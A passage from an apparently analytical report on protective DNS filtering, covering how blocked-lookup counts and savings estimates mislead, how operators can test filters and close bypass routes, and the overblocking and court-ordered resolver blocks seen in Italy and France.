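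Malware can inflate the count of blocked queries because it retries persistently. A person who taps a phishing link and gets an error may try once or twice more, but an infected camera that can't find its command-and-control server repeats the query day and night until someone cleans or unplugs it. The block itself can raise the count, because a device that had received an answer might not have needed to query again so soon.

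Quad9's *Trends H2 2025* reports that one domain belonging to Mirai, a family of malware that infects cameras, video recorders and home routers, drew more than 1.8 billion lookups between 19 November and 19 December 2025. That total doesn't show how many devices were infected, because it could have come from about 7,000 devices querying the domain every ten seconds or about 420,000 querying it every ten minutes.

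This wasn't a steady monthly rate either, because the domain dropped out of Quad9's top 50 in the next six months. Owners may have cleaned their devices, which would be good news, or the botnet may just have moved to another name.

A drop in lookups for malicious domains can be misleading, as Quad9's figures for a suspected botnet of cheap Android television boxes show. Lookups for one group of the botnet's machine-generated domain names fell from more than 930 million in January 2026 to fewer than 25 million in June. Meanwhile, lookups for two other control domains linked to infected television boxes rose from zero to 98 million a month. Anyone who tracked only the first group would have concluded that the problem was almost over.

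Some blocked lookups may not involve a potential victim. The largest category in Quad9's top 50 consists of 13 domains that imitate the security company CrowdStrike, whose faulty update crashed millions of computers in July 2024. These domains drew 4.6 billion lookups, about a third of the total. Eleven of them drew roughly 400 million each, and Quad9 takes this uniformity as a sign of automated traffic rather than people falling for a scam. Yet Quad9 concludes that criminals were "profitably exploiting" the outage, which can't be established from lookups alone.

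Other entries are open to dispute. The top 50 includes a public service that software uses to look up the location of an internet address. Criminals use this service heavily, but anyone else could use it too. The list also includes two domains of a child-tracking app that several threat feeds classify as stalkerware.

It would be more useful to count the separate devices or organisations that tried to reach each threat. An employer can do this because it can identify its own machines, but a public resolver can't do it easily, because many devices share an IP address and a good privacy policy limits what the resolver records.

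### The estimate of £59 million a year

While Nominet ran the UK's Protective DNS, it commissioned the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, to estimate how much money the service saved by blocking malicious domains. Nominet published the result as *Quantifying the financial savings Protective DNS brings to the UK public sector*. The government neither produced nor endorsed the report.

Cyentia analysed anonymised data from 267 public bodies between September 2019 and August 2020. They made about 13 billion lookups a month, and the service blocked about 5 million of them. That is one in 2,600, but the median organisation's rate was one in 62,000, and rates ranged from one in 100 to one in 10 million. The mean was nearly 19,000 blocked lookups a month per organisation, but about half had 137 or fewer, so a small number of organisations accounted for most of the blocked lookups.

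Cyentia therefore didn't use the raw count. It looked at the threats that the service had classed as command and control, because a machine that contacts such a server has usually been infected already. It then counted each named family of malware once per organisation per month, however many lookups there were. From these counts it ran 10,000 simulations of a year and attached a cost to each incident:

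| Type of incident | How Cyentia estimated the number | Avoided in a typical year | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Command-and-control threats blocked | 4,005 | Half an hour to two hours of staff time |
| Ransomware | Blocked threats from families known for ransomware or extortion | About 1,400 | £15,000 to £55,000, most likely £36,500 |
| Major | American data on publicly known breaches | A handful | Drawn from past public-sector losses |

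To estimate major incidents, Cyentia started from an earlier finding that an American public body has a 5.4% chance of at least one in a year. It multiplied this by a third, the share of breaches in which the attacker used the DNS at some stage. For 267 organisations, that comes to about five major incidents a year.

Savings were at least £59 million in half of the simulated years, below £48 million in 5% of them, and above £223 million in another 5%.

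### Testing the assumptions

Ransomware accounts for most of the £59 million, since 1,400 incidents at about £35,000 each cost roughly £50 million. The general incidents add at most about 8,000 hours of staff time, or well under £1 million at ordinary public-sector pay. Nominet's report plays down errors in the blocking data on the grounds that most losses come from major incidents. That may be true of the worst years, but in a typical year the result depends mainly on the ransomware count.

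That count looks much too high, because it would mean that the service saved each organisation from about five ransomware incidents a year. In a survey of businesses of all sizes in six countries by the security company OpenText (2025), 48% of respondents said their company had had a ransomware attack at some point. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, and some of those companies probably had DNS filters too. But it is hard to believe that a typical British council would have suffered five attacks every year without this one service.

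Several steps in the method could have inflated the number. Cyentia put a family in the ransomware category if extortion was one of its known behaviours, even if criminals also used it for other things. It then treated every contact with such a family as an attack that would have cost tens of thousands of pounds. But antivirus software might have removed the malware the next day, or the criminals might have found nothing worth holding to ransom. One machine that stayed infected for three months could count three times. Some lookups may also have come from security staff examining a suspicious link. Cyentia made no allowance for names blocklisted by mistake.

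Conversely, a block doesn't always stop the malware. If the program carries a second domain or a fixed address for its server, the attack can continue after the resolver refuses the first lookup. The model still counts the attack as fully prevented. It also treats every major breach that involved the DNS as one the service would have prevented.

The data also covered less time than the 12-month sample suggests. Cyentia estimated how often incidents occur in a year by scaling up data from what the report describes as four months, between April and August 2020. Those months may not have been typical, because many public employees had just begun working from home.

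Other choices lowered the estimate. Cyentia counted infections by the same malware in one organisation in the same month as one incident, even if they affected a hundred machines. It also left out lost working time and the harm to the public when services fail. It cites as an example the 2017 WannaCry attack, which led to 19,000 cancelled medical appointments and cost the health service £92 million.

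If only one in ten of the blocked ransomware contacts would have led to an incident, the saving on ransomware would fall from about £50 million to £5 million. Nobody knows the right fraction, so the £59 million is better read as the result of one set of assumptions than as a measurement. The underlying data do show that the service blocked lookups at more than 96% of the organisations, and that about 13% of the threats at a typical organisation were command-and-control traffic, a sign that malware had already got past other defences.

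Duan and colleagues cite government statistics showing that the same service blocked 11 billion of 810 billion lookups in 2022, or 1.4%. Two years earlier, the share was about 0.04%. A few very noisy networks or a broader blocklist would be enough to explain the rise, which is surely too large to come from more infections at British public bodies alone.

### Comparing organisations with and without a filter

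No independent study seems to have compared attack rates among similar organisations with and without a filter, though this would be the obvious way to measure what filtering prevents.

The nearest thing to a measurement of what the filter prevents comes from OpenText, which sells both DNS filtering and endpoint protection, the security software that runs on each computer. In 2025, customers who used both products had 7.6% fewer malware infections than customers who used only endpoint protection, according to OpenText (2026). The year before, the difference was 19.4%. A product sheet from OpenText (2024) gives 27.1%, taken from the company's 2023 report.

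All three figures favour the filter, but OpenText doesn't describe any adjustment for differences between the two groups, which could be large. In the 2024 data, 4.6% of businesses with 20 or fewer computers had an infection, compared with 85% of those with more than 500. Infection rates in riskier regions were six times those in safer ones. If the customers who bought both products were slightly smaller or more often American, that alone could produce a gap of 7.6%. Companies that pay for an extra layer of security may also be more careful in other ways. The shrinking gap might mean that filters are becoming less effective, or that the mix of customers has changed.

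The comparison may also understate the benefit, because OpenText counts infections on computers. If the filter stops installed malware from reaching its command-and-control server, the computer still counts as infected, even though the attacker never received the data.

*Measuring the Effectiveness of Digital Hygiene using Historical DNS Data* (2021) describes a small experiment with six civil society organisations in Central Asia, comparing four that received help with digital security to two that did not. The researchers installed a DNS filter at the organisations and used the number of attacks it intercepted to judge whether the help had worked. Because the filter was the measuring instrument, the experiment can't show what the filter itself prevented.

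A government could run a randomised trial of a filtering service at little extra cost. When more schools or hospitals want to join than the operator can connect at once, it could choose the order by lottery and compare those connected early with those still waiting. The outcome data would have to come from outside the filter, such as from insurance claims, fraud reports or the hours staff spend removing malware from computers. Serious attacks are rare, so the trial would need hundreds of organisations or several years.

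### A test procedure for an operator

An operator can't run such a trial alone, but can check in an afternoon whether the filter works. The tool `dig`, which comes with BIND, sends a single lookup and prints the full reply. If the filter's address is 192.0.2.53, these commands ask it for an IPv4 address, an IPv6 address and a text record, and then for the IPv4 address again over encrypted DNS:

```
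dig @192.0.2.53 parcel-fee.example A
dig @192.0.2.53 parcel-fee.example AAAA
dig @192.0.2.53 parcel-fee.example TXT
dig +tls @192.0.2.53 parcel-fee.example A
```

A full test could go like this:

1. Collect malicious names from a source that doesn't supply the filter, such as phishing messages that staff reported this week. Keep new names apart from old ones, because new names show how quickly the blocklist grows and old ones show whether it drops entries too soon. Add ordinary sites that must work, including those of business partners.
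2. Look up each malicious name through an unfiltered resolver at about the same time, and discard any that no longer resolve. Use a separate test machine and don't open the pages.
3. Ask the filter for several record types for each name. Check that the true address doesn't appear anywhere in the reply.
4. Repeat the test over IPv6 and encrypted DNS, through every backup resolver, and from a work laptop on a home connection.
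5. Open the warning page, and confirm that the organisation or its provider still controls the address and the domain name behind it.
6. After the batch of blocked lookups, look up an ordinary site from the same machine. If the resolver has stopped answering, an attacker may be able to cut off other users in the same way. Get the provider's agreement first if someone else runs the resolver.
7. On a spare resolver, disconnect the blocklist feed. See whether lookups fail or go through unfiltered, and whether anyone receives an alert.
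8. Each week, list the machines that tried to reach a command-and-control domain, and have someone examine each one.

The last step is the most likely to prevent harm, because blocking a lookup leaves the malware on the machine. It also gives the operator a better measure than the number of blocked lookups. If technicians find infections on eight of ten listed machines, the filter is catching infections that the other defences missed. If they find none, the blocklist probably needs review.

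If the filter blocks 80 of 100 live malicious names, its true rate for names of that kind could be between about 72% and 88%, so a change of a few points between monthly tests of this size is weak evidence that the filter has changed. A single failure in steps 3 to 7 matters more, because it usually comes from a setting that someone can fix the same day.

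## How blocked domains are still reached, and what network operators do about it

A filter can't block traffic that never reaches it, even if it passes every test. How much it misses depends on who or what is trying to reach the blocked domain. Someone who gets the parcel text doesn't want to visit a fake payment page, so they won't try to get around the block on parcel-fee.example, but someone looking for a pirated football stream may well try. Malware will try if its author programmed it to.

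### The routes round a block

Aaron, summarising SSAC's report, lists three ways users get around DNS blocking. The simplest is to switch to another resolver, which he considers easy even for people without technical skills. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a device's traffic, usually including its DNS lookups, through an encrypted connection to a server elsewhere, so the local resolver never receives those lookups. Tor passes the traffic through several servers in turn, which also makes the user harder to trace. Internet Society's *Mandated DNS Blocking* (2025) adds that a device can run its own recursive resolver, which would query the authoritative servers directly.

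Software can also avoid the filter without the user knowing. A browser, app or piece of malware can send encrypted lookups to a resolver its developer chose. Malware can also contain its server's IP address, so it doesn't need a lookup, or collect its instructions from an account on a legitimate platform, such as a file-sharing or messaging service. In that case the resolver receives only the platform's domain name, so it can't block the account without blocking the whole platform, which many people use legitimately.

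### People who want the protection

DNS blocking is most effective for people who want it, because a phisher can't change the resolver on a victim's phone. For them, the main risk is that the device or its software accidentally bypasses the filter.

Browsers can bypass DNS blocking by sending lookups to a different resolver. In February 2020 Firefox began sending American users' lookups over encrypted DNS to resolvers approved by its developer, Mozilla, regardless of which resolver the device was set to use. Krebs (2020) told US agencies in *Addressing Domain Name System Resolution on Federal Networks* that Chrome instead keeps the user's existing resolver and encrypts lookups if that resolver supports it. A filtering provider's customers could therefore lose the filter in Firefox but would keep it in Chrome.

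Devices can also reach a blocked domain through a backup resolver. In APNIC Labs' *Resolver Centrality* (2021), 15% of users had their lookups sent to Google's resolver first. When APNIC's server returned an error, which led devices to try their other resolvers, the share of users whose lookups reached Google rose to 29%. A filter should therefore not block a name by returning a server error.

Encrypted DNS made up very little of all DNS traffic in 2021. Hynek (2021) describes measurements at a large European internet provider, a European university and a global security company, each of which had at least a thousand times as much conventional DNS traffic as encrypted. The researchers identified DNS over HTTPS (DoH) by the names of the most popular services, so they would have missed small ones. Encrypted DNS has since become easier to use, partly because Windows 11 supports it, so its share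 has probably grown.

Someone who believes a scam parcel message may mistake the block for a technical fault and try again on mobile data. A clear notice that the site is blocked could prevent this.

### People who want the blocked site

A resolver block is weak against someone determined to reach a site. About a fifth of the world's users rely on public resolvers, most of which don't apply the local provider's blocks. Sadeghi Jahromi, Abdou and van Oorschot (2025), in *A Survey and Evaluation Framework for Secure DNS Resolution*, cite a 2019 study in which 13% of clients used one of the four largest outside resolver services. Neither figure measures how many people changed resolver to get round a block, because some wanted speed or privacy and others have a provider that forwards their lookups to Google without asking them.

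Aaron says VPN use is widespread but gives no number. He concludes that blocking mainly affects people who don't know the alternatives, and that providers can't use it to cut off a site completely. Blocking may still deter a casual visitor who won't change a setting. The site's owner can also respond, for example by moving to a new domain name.

Blocking sites that people want can weaken protection against phishing. A customer who switches to an unfiltered resolver to watch one football match also loses the block on parcel-fee.example, and may never switch back. In Badiei's account, Douglas Fischer, a Brazilian network engineer, warns that people lose trust in providers that block domains without explanation. Providers therefore have reason to keep threat filters separate from other blocking, or at least to tell users which kind they have run into.

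Some governments try to close these routes by law. ICANN's *SSAC Lightning Talks (1 of 2)* (2026) describes a law against illegal football streaming that now covers VPN services and recursive resolvers in any jurisdiction.

### How much malware depends on the DNS

Articles about DNS security often say that more than 91% of malware uses the DNS. The figure comes from an annual security report by Cisco (2016), which sells DNS filtering. Cisco ran malware in sandboxes, isolated machines that record what a program does, and found that 91.3% of the malware it had validated as "known bad" used the DNS to contact a command-and-control server, steal data or redirect traffic.

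Cisco's short description of its method is somewhat confusing and gives no sample size. Cisco says it removed malware that didn't use the DNS, or used it only to check for an internet connection, and that all the remaining malware was contacting bad or suspicious sites. The 91.3% is therefore probably the share of the original sample that remained, since a percentage of only the remaining malware would have to be 100%.

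Cisco's claim that 91.3% of "known bad" malware uses the DNS became broader as people repeated it. A graphic in Cisco's own report omits the words "known bad". Cisco's press release keeps them but rounds the number up to "nearly 92 percent". CircleID's *92 Percent of Malware Use DNS as a Key Capability* (2016) uses the higher number and omits the qualifier. Even the original figure doesn't show that a resolver block would have stopped 91.3% of the programs, because it includes any malware that uses the DNS but could work without it.

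In a newer study, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, analysed more than 4 million sandbox reports from a 30-day period. About 20% of the malware samples showed command-and-control activity, and 45.3% of those made at least one connection to an IP address without first looking up a domain name. The share was 42.0% after Unit 42 excluded programs that were scanning the network in bulk. Such direct connections made up 23.2% of all attempts to reach a command-and-control server.

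The two findings are compatible because a program can use both names and fixed addresses. By Unit 42's figures, nearly 55% of the active samples looked up a name before every connection, and about 77% of all connection attempts followed a lookup. A resolver with a complete blocklist could have interfered with those samples and attempts. It could also have interfered with some of the remaining samples, since a program that makes one direct connection may need a name for another task.

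Unit 42's method leaves the share of malware that avoids the filter uncertain. It left out connections to common legitimate services, so its count would miss malware that uses a popular platform as a relay. And if a program looked up its server over encrypted DNS and the sandbox couldn't read the lookup, the next connection would look like a direct one, even though the program had used DNS through another resolver. Palo Alto Networks also sells a product that blocks direct connections, which gives it a reason to emphasize them.

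DNS blocking works better against some types of malware than others. Mozi, a botnet of home routers and similar devices, spreads between devices by IP address and has no central domain to block. Unit 42 found two groups using the same spyware, SectopRAT, against schools and universities. SectopRAT sent victims' browsing data and passwords to fixed IP addresses, so none of this traffic would have passed through a DNS filter. But malware that generates its own domain names, as Conficker did, depends on DNS lookups to reach them.

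### What operators can do about each route

A network's operator can close some of these routes at the firewall, which controls what traffic leaves the network. *Secure Domain Name System (DNS) Deployment Guide* (Rose, Liu and Gibson, 2026), the current guidance from the US standards agency NIST, gives countermeasures for most of the DNS routes. Liu and Gibson work for Infoblox, which sells protective DNS, but these firewall measures don't require its products.

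| Route | Operator's reply | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Another resolver, or one on the device | Let only approved resolvers send ordinary DNS traffic out (port 53) | On networks the operator doesn't control |
| DNS over TLS or QUIC | Block their usual port, 853 | If the service uses a different port |
| DNS over HTTPS | Block the names and addresses of known services, or decrypt and inspect web traffic | With small private resolvers, and on personal devices |
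| VPN or Tor | Block known services and restrict what users can install | With private or new servers, and on personal devices |
| Address built into the program | Block known bad addresses, or allow only addresses that a recent lookup returned | When the server moves or shares an address with legitimate sites |
| Legitimate platform as a relay | Block the platform, or look for malware on the device | When people need the platform, or the malware escapes detection |

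A port is a number that identifies which service a message is for. Ordinary DNS uses port 53, so a firewall can stop devices from contacting outside resolvers by blocking that port for everything except the approved resolvers. The same rule stops a device from getting around the approved resolvers by running its own. A blocked attempt may reveal a misconfigured laptop or malware. Cisco reported finding outside resolvers in use on customers' networks without their knowledge.

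DoH is harder to block because it uses port 443, the same port as the rest of the encrypted web. The operator can use a response policy zone to block the names of known DoH services so that software can't look up their addresses, but this fails if the software already has the address. A firewall can block the addresses themselves, though this also blocks any ordinary websites that share them.

Both measures also depend on a complete list. Hynek and his colleagues found 131 working IPv4 addresses in public lists of DoH resolvers, and 931 when they scanned the whole IPv4 internet. Even this scan missed resolvers that answer only if the client already knows their name. No name was registered for 251 of the 931 addresses, which suggested to Hynek that individuals were running them on a small scale. A missing name is weak evidence of who runs a server, but he still argues persuasively that small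 private resolvers are the main reason nobody can block DoH entirely.

An organisation can do without a list by decrypting its users' web traffic at a gateway, inspecting it and encrypting it again. This requires a certificate on every device, so it rarely works for visitors' phones. It also exposes staff members' private browsing to their employer, which is a large loss of privacy for the sake of catching a few stray lookups.

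To stop malware that has its server's IP address built in, a network operator can block IP addresses as well as domain names. Spamhaus counted 14,952 botnet command-and-control servers in the first half of 2026. A firewall can handle a list of that length, but the list has to be updated as the servers change addresses. In one campaign that Unit 42 describes, the malware changed its server's address and port on a schedule. It also used a public cloud in Brazil, where blocking an address might have cut off other customers too.

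Unit 42 proposes a stricter rule that needs no list of bad addresses:

1. The firewall watches the answers that the approved resolver gives.
2. It records each address in those answers, with a time limit.
3. When a device opens a connection, the firewall checks whether the address is on the record and still within its limit.
4. If not, it blocks the connection, unless the address or the type of traffic is on a list of exceptions.

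Blocking connections to addresses the firewall hasn't seen in a DNS answer would also stop many connections that follow a lookup through an unapproved resolver. Internet calls and some smart devices have good reasons to connect directly to addresses, so the rule needs exceptions. Unit 42 found that only about 1% of harmless programs in its sandboxes connected to untrusted addresses, but a sandbox doesn't reproduce everything on an office network. Malware could also pass the check by using a shared cloud address if someone has just looked up a legitimate site at that address.

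Cameras and industrial equipment usually need to contact only a few systems, so Rose and colleagues suggest letting them look up only the names they need. Registering new domains then doesn't help an attacker, because the devices can't look them up. Network operators still need a firewall rule to block malware that connects directly to a fixed IP address.

### Government guidance on keeping lookups inside the filter

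In 2020, Krebs, then CISA's director, told US civilian agencies to turn off DoH in their browsers because the federal filter didn't support it. The filter's replacement does, and CISA's *Encrypted DNS Implementation Guidance* (2024) now tells agencies to use encrypted DNS wherever their equipment allows, but only with approved resolvers. In its example schedule, agencies first adopt the filter, then block unapproved DNS traffic, and then encrypt lookups.

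CISA warns that network rules aren't enough, because a browser or operating system update can introduce new settings that avoid the filter. It wants agencies to manage those settings centrally and reverse unauthorised changes automatically. How well this works depends on the management tool. Users can't override an agency's Firefox settings on Windows computers in its central directory, but on other machines a policy file may set only defaults, which users can change. Some Chrome policies apply only while the user is signed in to a work account.

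Agencies can also configure their resolvers to refuse queries for a test domain that Firefox looks up, which turns off DoH in copies of Firefox with default settings. This prevents users from bypassing the resolver by accident but doesn't stop a user who has turned DoH on deliberately.

Backup resolvers, which the NCSC recommends, need similar care. CISA allows agencies to use a public resolver if the federal filter fails, but warns that DNS software often doesn't strictly follow the order of its resolvers and may use the backup even when the filter is working. Agencies are supposed to prevent this and set up an alert for when the backup is in use. They also have to turn off a feature called root hints, which can make a resolver skip the filter and start its own search at the root servers.

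In Britain, the NCSC's app connects laptops outside the office directly to Protective DNS. CISA's 2024 guidance, by contrast, assumes that individual devices can't use the US federal filter directly, because the encrypted DNS protocols don't let the filter check who is sending a query. Lookups from a laptop at home have to go through the agency's VPN, which can be slow, or through a commercial security service that passes them on.

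CISA asks agencies to apply the rules to guest Wi-Fi too, and to give guests a separate range of addresses so that analysts can tell their traffic from the agency's own.

CISA (2020) said that agencies usually had good intentions when they bypassed its older filter. Some wanted protections that CISA didn't offer, and others had phones or cloud servers that the filter couldn't easily cover. Making the approved resolver work well for those devices may prevent more bypassing than adding another firewall rule.

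### Homes, phones and other people's devices

Most of these countermeasures depend on one organisation controlling both the network and the device. An internet provider controls only the network and has no right to manage its customers' laptops. It could block all outside resolvers, but that would stop customers from choosing Quad9 or a family filter and would interfere with their privacy. A provider that filters by default therefore has to accept that customers can switch to another resolver.

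Users who leave their provider's resolver don't always lose protection. According to Security Magazine, the NSA considered outside DoH resolvers potentially good for home and mobile users whose networks have no DNS security, but advised enterprises to block all resolvers except their own. Switching from an unfiltered provider to Quad9 adds protection, and a user who already has a threat filter may lose very little by moving to another.

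Phones change networks, and therefore resolvers, several times a day. CISA cautions that even a device managed by an agency can bypass the approved service outside the office if it is misconfigured, and that the agency may not notice without other checks. On a personal phone, the owner has to choose a filter and keep it turned on.

Home cameras and television boxes are among the hardest devices to protect this way. Their owners seldom look at the network settings, and no administrator watches for unusual connections. If malware on a camera connects to a fixed IP address, switching the home to Quad9 won't stop it. The owner has to update, reset or replace the camera.

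### Combining coverage, timing and bypass

A simple calculation shows how the gaps combine:

```
protection = share of users filtered
           × share of harmful lookups listed in time
           × share of lookups that do not go round the filter

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27, or 27%
```

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measured. Suppose users and their devices make 1,000 attempts to reach harmful domains. If half of the users have a filter and everyone makes the same number of attempts, 500 come from filtered users. Suppose the blocklist includes the domain in time for 300 of those, and one in ten of the 300 bypasses the filter. The resolver then blocks 270.

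Changing the inputs shows where an improvement would help most. All the values in this table are illustrative too, except that the 0.77 for malware is borrowed from Unit 42's measurement:

| Case | Filtered | Listed in time | Not going round | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 27% |
| Nobody goes round the filter | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 30% |
| Faster blocklists | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 36% |
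| More users behind the filter | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 43% |
| Employer with managed devices | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.98 | 59% |
| Malware | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.77 | 23% |
| People who want a blocked site | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 10% |

With the starting values, even a perfect defence against bypass would add only three percentage points. A government that wants to protect the public from phishing would do better to get more people to use a filter. An employer that already covers every device gains most from faster blocklist updates. For a site that people want to visit, the authorities know which name to block, so the list can be complete, but blocking still works poorly because so many people bypass it.

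Each share has to describe the traffic left after the previous step. The 60%, for example, has to be the share of filtered users' harmful lookups that are for listed domains, because these users may face different threats from everyone else. Malware that uses a fixed address makes no lookup, so it has to count as bypassing the filter. Unit 42's 77% refers to connection attempts in a sandbox and could be quite different on real networks.

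The result is also a share of attempts, not of harm prevented, because a single successful connection can be enough for malware.

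## Wrong blocks and court-ordered blocks

A rule that blocks a malicious domain such as parcel-fee.example can also block a legitimate site if the rule is too broad or out of date. Such mistakes occur in threat filters and are harder to correct when a court or regulator has ordered the block. Courts in France, Belgium and Italy have ordered public resolvers to block sites that some users want to visit, mostly pirate sports streams.

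### How a resolver blocks too much

One common mistake is setting a rule too high in the name hierarchy, such as blocking a whole hosting service to stop one customer's phishing page. Aaron notes that a rule for a top-level domain would block every name under it. Domain Name Wire's *Report urges caution on governments use of DNS blocking* (2025) mentions a site with thousands of subdomains that the US government took down because of the content on one of them. The takedown affected everyone, while a resolver rule at the same level would have blocked the same subdomains only for that resolver's users.

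Another mistake is to block a shared service because one person abused it. In October 2024 Italian internet providers blocked drive.usercontent.google.com under the country's anti-piracy scheme, and Google Drive stopped working for their customers. The authorities lifted the block after about five and a half hours, but old answers stayed in DNS caches and the disruption lasted about a day.

A block can also outlive the site it was meant for. In October 2026 the news site TorrentFreak registered two expired domains, rktv.top and ap-live.top, that were on a French list of pirate tennis streams. *Inside a French Piracy Blocklist*, by Van der Sar, reports that TorrentFreak put up a short page on each, stating that it owned the domain for research and offered no streams. The pages loaded in the Netherlands, but in France Google's resolver refused to look up rktv.top, and the providers Bouygues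 Telecom and Free sent visitors to a page advertising licensed sports broadcasts.

The same could happen with a threat blocklist if the phisher let parcel-fee.example expire and a real courier bought it. A publisher could compare each listing's date with the domain's current registration date and review any entry older than the registration. Deleting all old entries would be a poor solution, because some malicious domains stay active for years.

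### Measured damage from Italy's Piracy Shield

Italy's Piracy Shield lets copyright holders submit domain names and IP addresses to a platform overseen by the communications regulator, AGCOM. Internet providers must block them within 30 minutes. No judge reviews each request first, and the list is secret.

Raffaele Sommese presented a study of the scheme to SSAC in June 2026, and ICANN published a transcript. The researchers started from a leaked copy of the list and checked its entries against an AGCOM web page that shows whether a given name or address is blocked. They counted about 10,000 IPv4 addresses and 42,000 hostnames that providers had blocked between February 2024 and June 2025. At the end of that period, 98% of the addresses and 44% of the hostnames were still blocked.

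Researchers looked for unrelated sites affected by the blocks by searching records of 1.8 billion hostnames for any that depended on a blocked address. About 7,000 did, and about 2,000 of those answered web requests. The researchers confirmed by hand that 510 were unrelated to streaming and 617 were streaming sites. Blocks on a few addresses at large hosting companies caused most of the damage. In an earlier case, a block on one rented server disrupted 325 domains belonging to a Portuguese hosting company, which noticed only because its Italian customers stopped responding to invoices.

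All of those victims were on blocked IP addresses, so they are evidence against address blocking but little evidence about blocking names at a resolver. Name blocks appear to have done less damage in the study. About a tenth of the 18,000 hostnames still blocked no longer resolved, and new owners had re-registered 119 hostnames. But counting names understates the harm from a mistake like the Google Drive block, which probably affected more people than the blocks on all 510 small sites combined.

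Sommese said that the number of legal subscriptions was the same as in 2023 and that streamers had moved to new names and addresses. He thought governments should use name blocking only as a last resort and for a short time, since a football match lasts 90 minutes but Piracy Shield's blocks can last for years. Van der Sar's *Court Upholds Belgian Pirate DNS Blocking Order, OpenDNS Exit Looms* describes an order that comes closer to this, requiring resolvers to block pirate streams only on match days. Cisco still said it would suspend its OpenDNS service in Belgium and appeal.

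### How an owner can get a domain unblocked

The domain's owner first has to discover the block. Aaron warns that people can mistake a block for a hosting failure, a wrong setting or an attack, and may then waste time fixing the wrong problem. A quick way to check is to look up the name through several resolvers, including one in the affected country.

If a threat filter blocked the domain, the owner can ask the resolver's operator for an exception and find out which feed supplied the name. Quad9 has a public page for checking whether it blocks a domain. An exception in the operator's own zone can take effect within minutes, but the owner should also ask the feed's publisher to remove the entry, because other resolvers may use the same feed.

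A resolver operator usually can't lift a court-ordered block on its own authority. In Italy, an owner has five days to ask for a domain to be unblocked, which is little use to someone who doesn't know about the block or buys the domain a year later. In France, it's unclear whether a new owner can get a domain removed from a court-ordered list. The media regulator, Arcom, which adds domains to these lists, didn't respond when TorrentFreak asked.

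Arcom doesn't publish these updates either. Van der Sar reconstructed the tennis list from notices that Google files with Lumen, a public database of removal demands. Lumen shows the full lists of domains only to people who request access. A regulator could fix much of this by publishing each blocked domain with its case number, the date the block ends and an address for complaints. The published list would also help viewers find pirate sites, though they can already find streams with a search engine.

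### Error codes for deliberate blocks

A blocked name often produces the same message in a browser as a misspelled one. An internet standard from 2020, RFC 8914, lets a resolver add a code to its reply that explains the failure. Four of these extended DNS error codes matter here:

| Code | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Blocked | The resolver's operator blocks the name under its own security policy |
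| 16 | Censored | Someone else, such as a court, requires the operator to block the name |
| 17 | Filtered | The user or customer asked for this kind of filtering |
| 18 | Prohibited | The resolver does not serve this client |

A resolver can also add a short text. When Google refused to look up rktv.top in France, it returned code 16 and a message that the name was "subject to a judicial injunction or other governmental blocking order for FR". Tools such as `dig` show this message, but browsers don't, so an ordinary visitor to rktv.top saw only that the site couldn't be reached.

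A warning page is easier to see but works badly with HTTPS, because the browser shows a certificate error first. Aaron points out that people who click through these errors to read a block notice learn to ignore a warning that protects them from real attacks. If browsers displayed the error codes, operators could explain a block without causing a certificate error. The codes are unsigned, so a browser should trust them only if its connection to the resolver is encrypted.

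SSAC recommends that resolver operators use the codes. It also recommends that anyone who orders or carries out DNS blocking understand its effects and follow four guidelines:

- work out whether blocking will achieve the aim;
- have a clear policy on what to block, with a defined process for making and reviewing decisions;
- use a method that minimises overblocking and other damage;
- avoid affecting networks or users outside the organisation's control.

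SSAC takes no position on whether any particular block is justified. Its last guideline is hard for a public resolver to follow when a national court orders a block, because the resolver has users worldwide.

### The French orders, 2024 to 2026

French sports law lets a broadcaster ask the Paris court for blocking orders against anyone able to help stop the piracy of live matches. Smith (2026), in *Quad9 Is Leaving France*, traces this power to a law of October 2021. An order covers the sites already identified and any domains the broadcaster later reports through Arcom.

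The pay-television company Canal+ first obtained blocking orders against internet providers. Viewers could get around those blocks by switching to a public resolver, so in December 2023 Canal+ sued Google, Cloudflare and Cisco. In May and June 2024 a French court ordered all three to block about 117 domains. Google complied. On 28 June Cisco withdrew OpenDNS from France, which TorrentFreak's *OpenDNS Suspends Service in France Due to Canal+ Piracy Blocking Order* describes as a response to the ruling.

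That December Canal+ won three more orders, this time against Quad9 and another resolver operator, Vercara. Quad9 said it had to comply because of the Lugano Convention, a treaty under which Swiss courts can enforce French judgments. It announced that it would appeal and that it would block the sites worldwide, since it couldn't limit the block to France.

In May 2025 the court rejected, for lack of evidence, a request by the Qatari broadcaster beIN Sports against Google, Cloudflare and Quad9. But on 27 March 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal upheld blocking by Google, Cloudflare and Cisco. It found the measure technically feasible and proportionate, according to Advanced Television's *Canal+ welcomes Paris Court anti-piracy DNS ruling* (2026). Cloudflare and Cisco had argued that their resolvers were neutral services, as *France Keeps Breaking the Internet to Stop Piracy* recounts, but the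 court rejected all five appeals.

On 17 April, the Paris court issued 18 orders protecting Formula 1 and MotoGP broadcasts. They covered internet providers, search engines, VPN services and resolvers. The rulings against Quad9 and Whalebone, which runs DNS4EU, were default judgments because neither had filed a defence. Quad9 had already stayed out of one French case because it couldn't afford to defend itself, according to TorrentFreak's *DNS Provider Quad9 Sees Piracy Blocking Orders as "Existential Threat"*.

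Whalebone complied and confirmed to TorrentFreak that it had applied the blocks to DNS4EU users everywhere. The orders covered only access from French territory, according to TorrentFreak's *EU-Funded DNS Provider Must Block Pirate Sites, French Court Rules*. DNS4EU users in Germany, for example, are therefore subject to the French sports blocks too. Whalebone says it discloses every domain it blocks for legal reasons.

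Sanctions can also be grounds for such orders. On 15 July 2026 France's highest administrative court dismissed Cloudflare's challenge to an Arcom order that required the company's resolver to block Russian media outlets under EU sanctions, as EU DisinfoLab (2026) reports. The same month, the French parliament passed a law that allows new pirate domains to be added to a blocklist automatically during a live broadcast, with Arcom reviewing them afterwards.

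### Quad9's penalty and withdrawal

On 13 May 2026 beIN obtained an order requiring Google, Whalebone and Quad9 to block six domains that streamed women's tennis. beIN also asked for a penalty of €2,000 a day for each domain that Quad9 failed to block. The court refused because it saw no sign at that point that Quad9 intended to resist.

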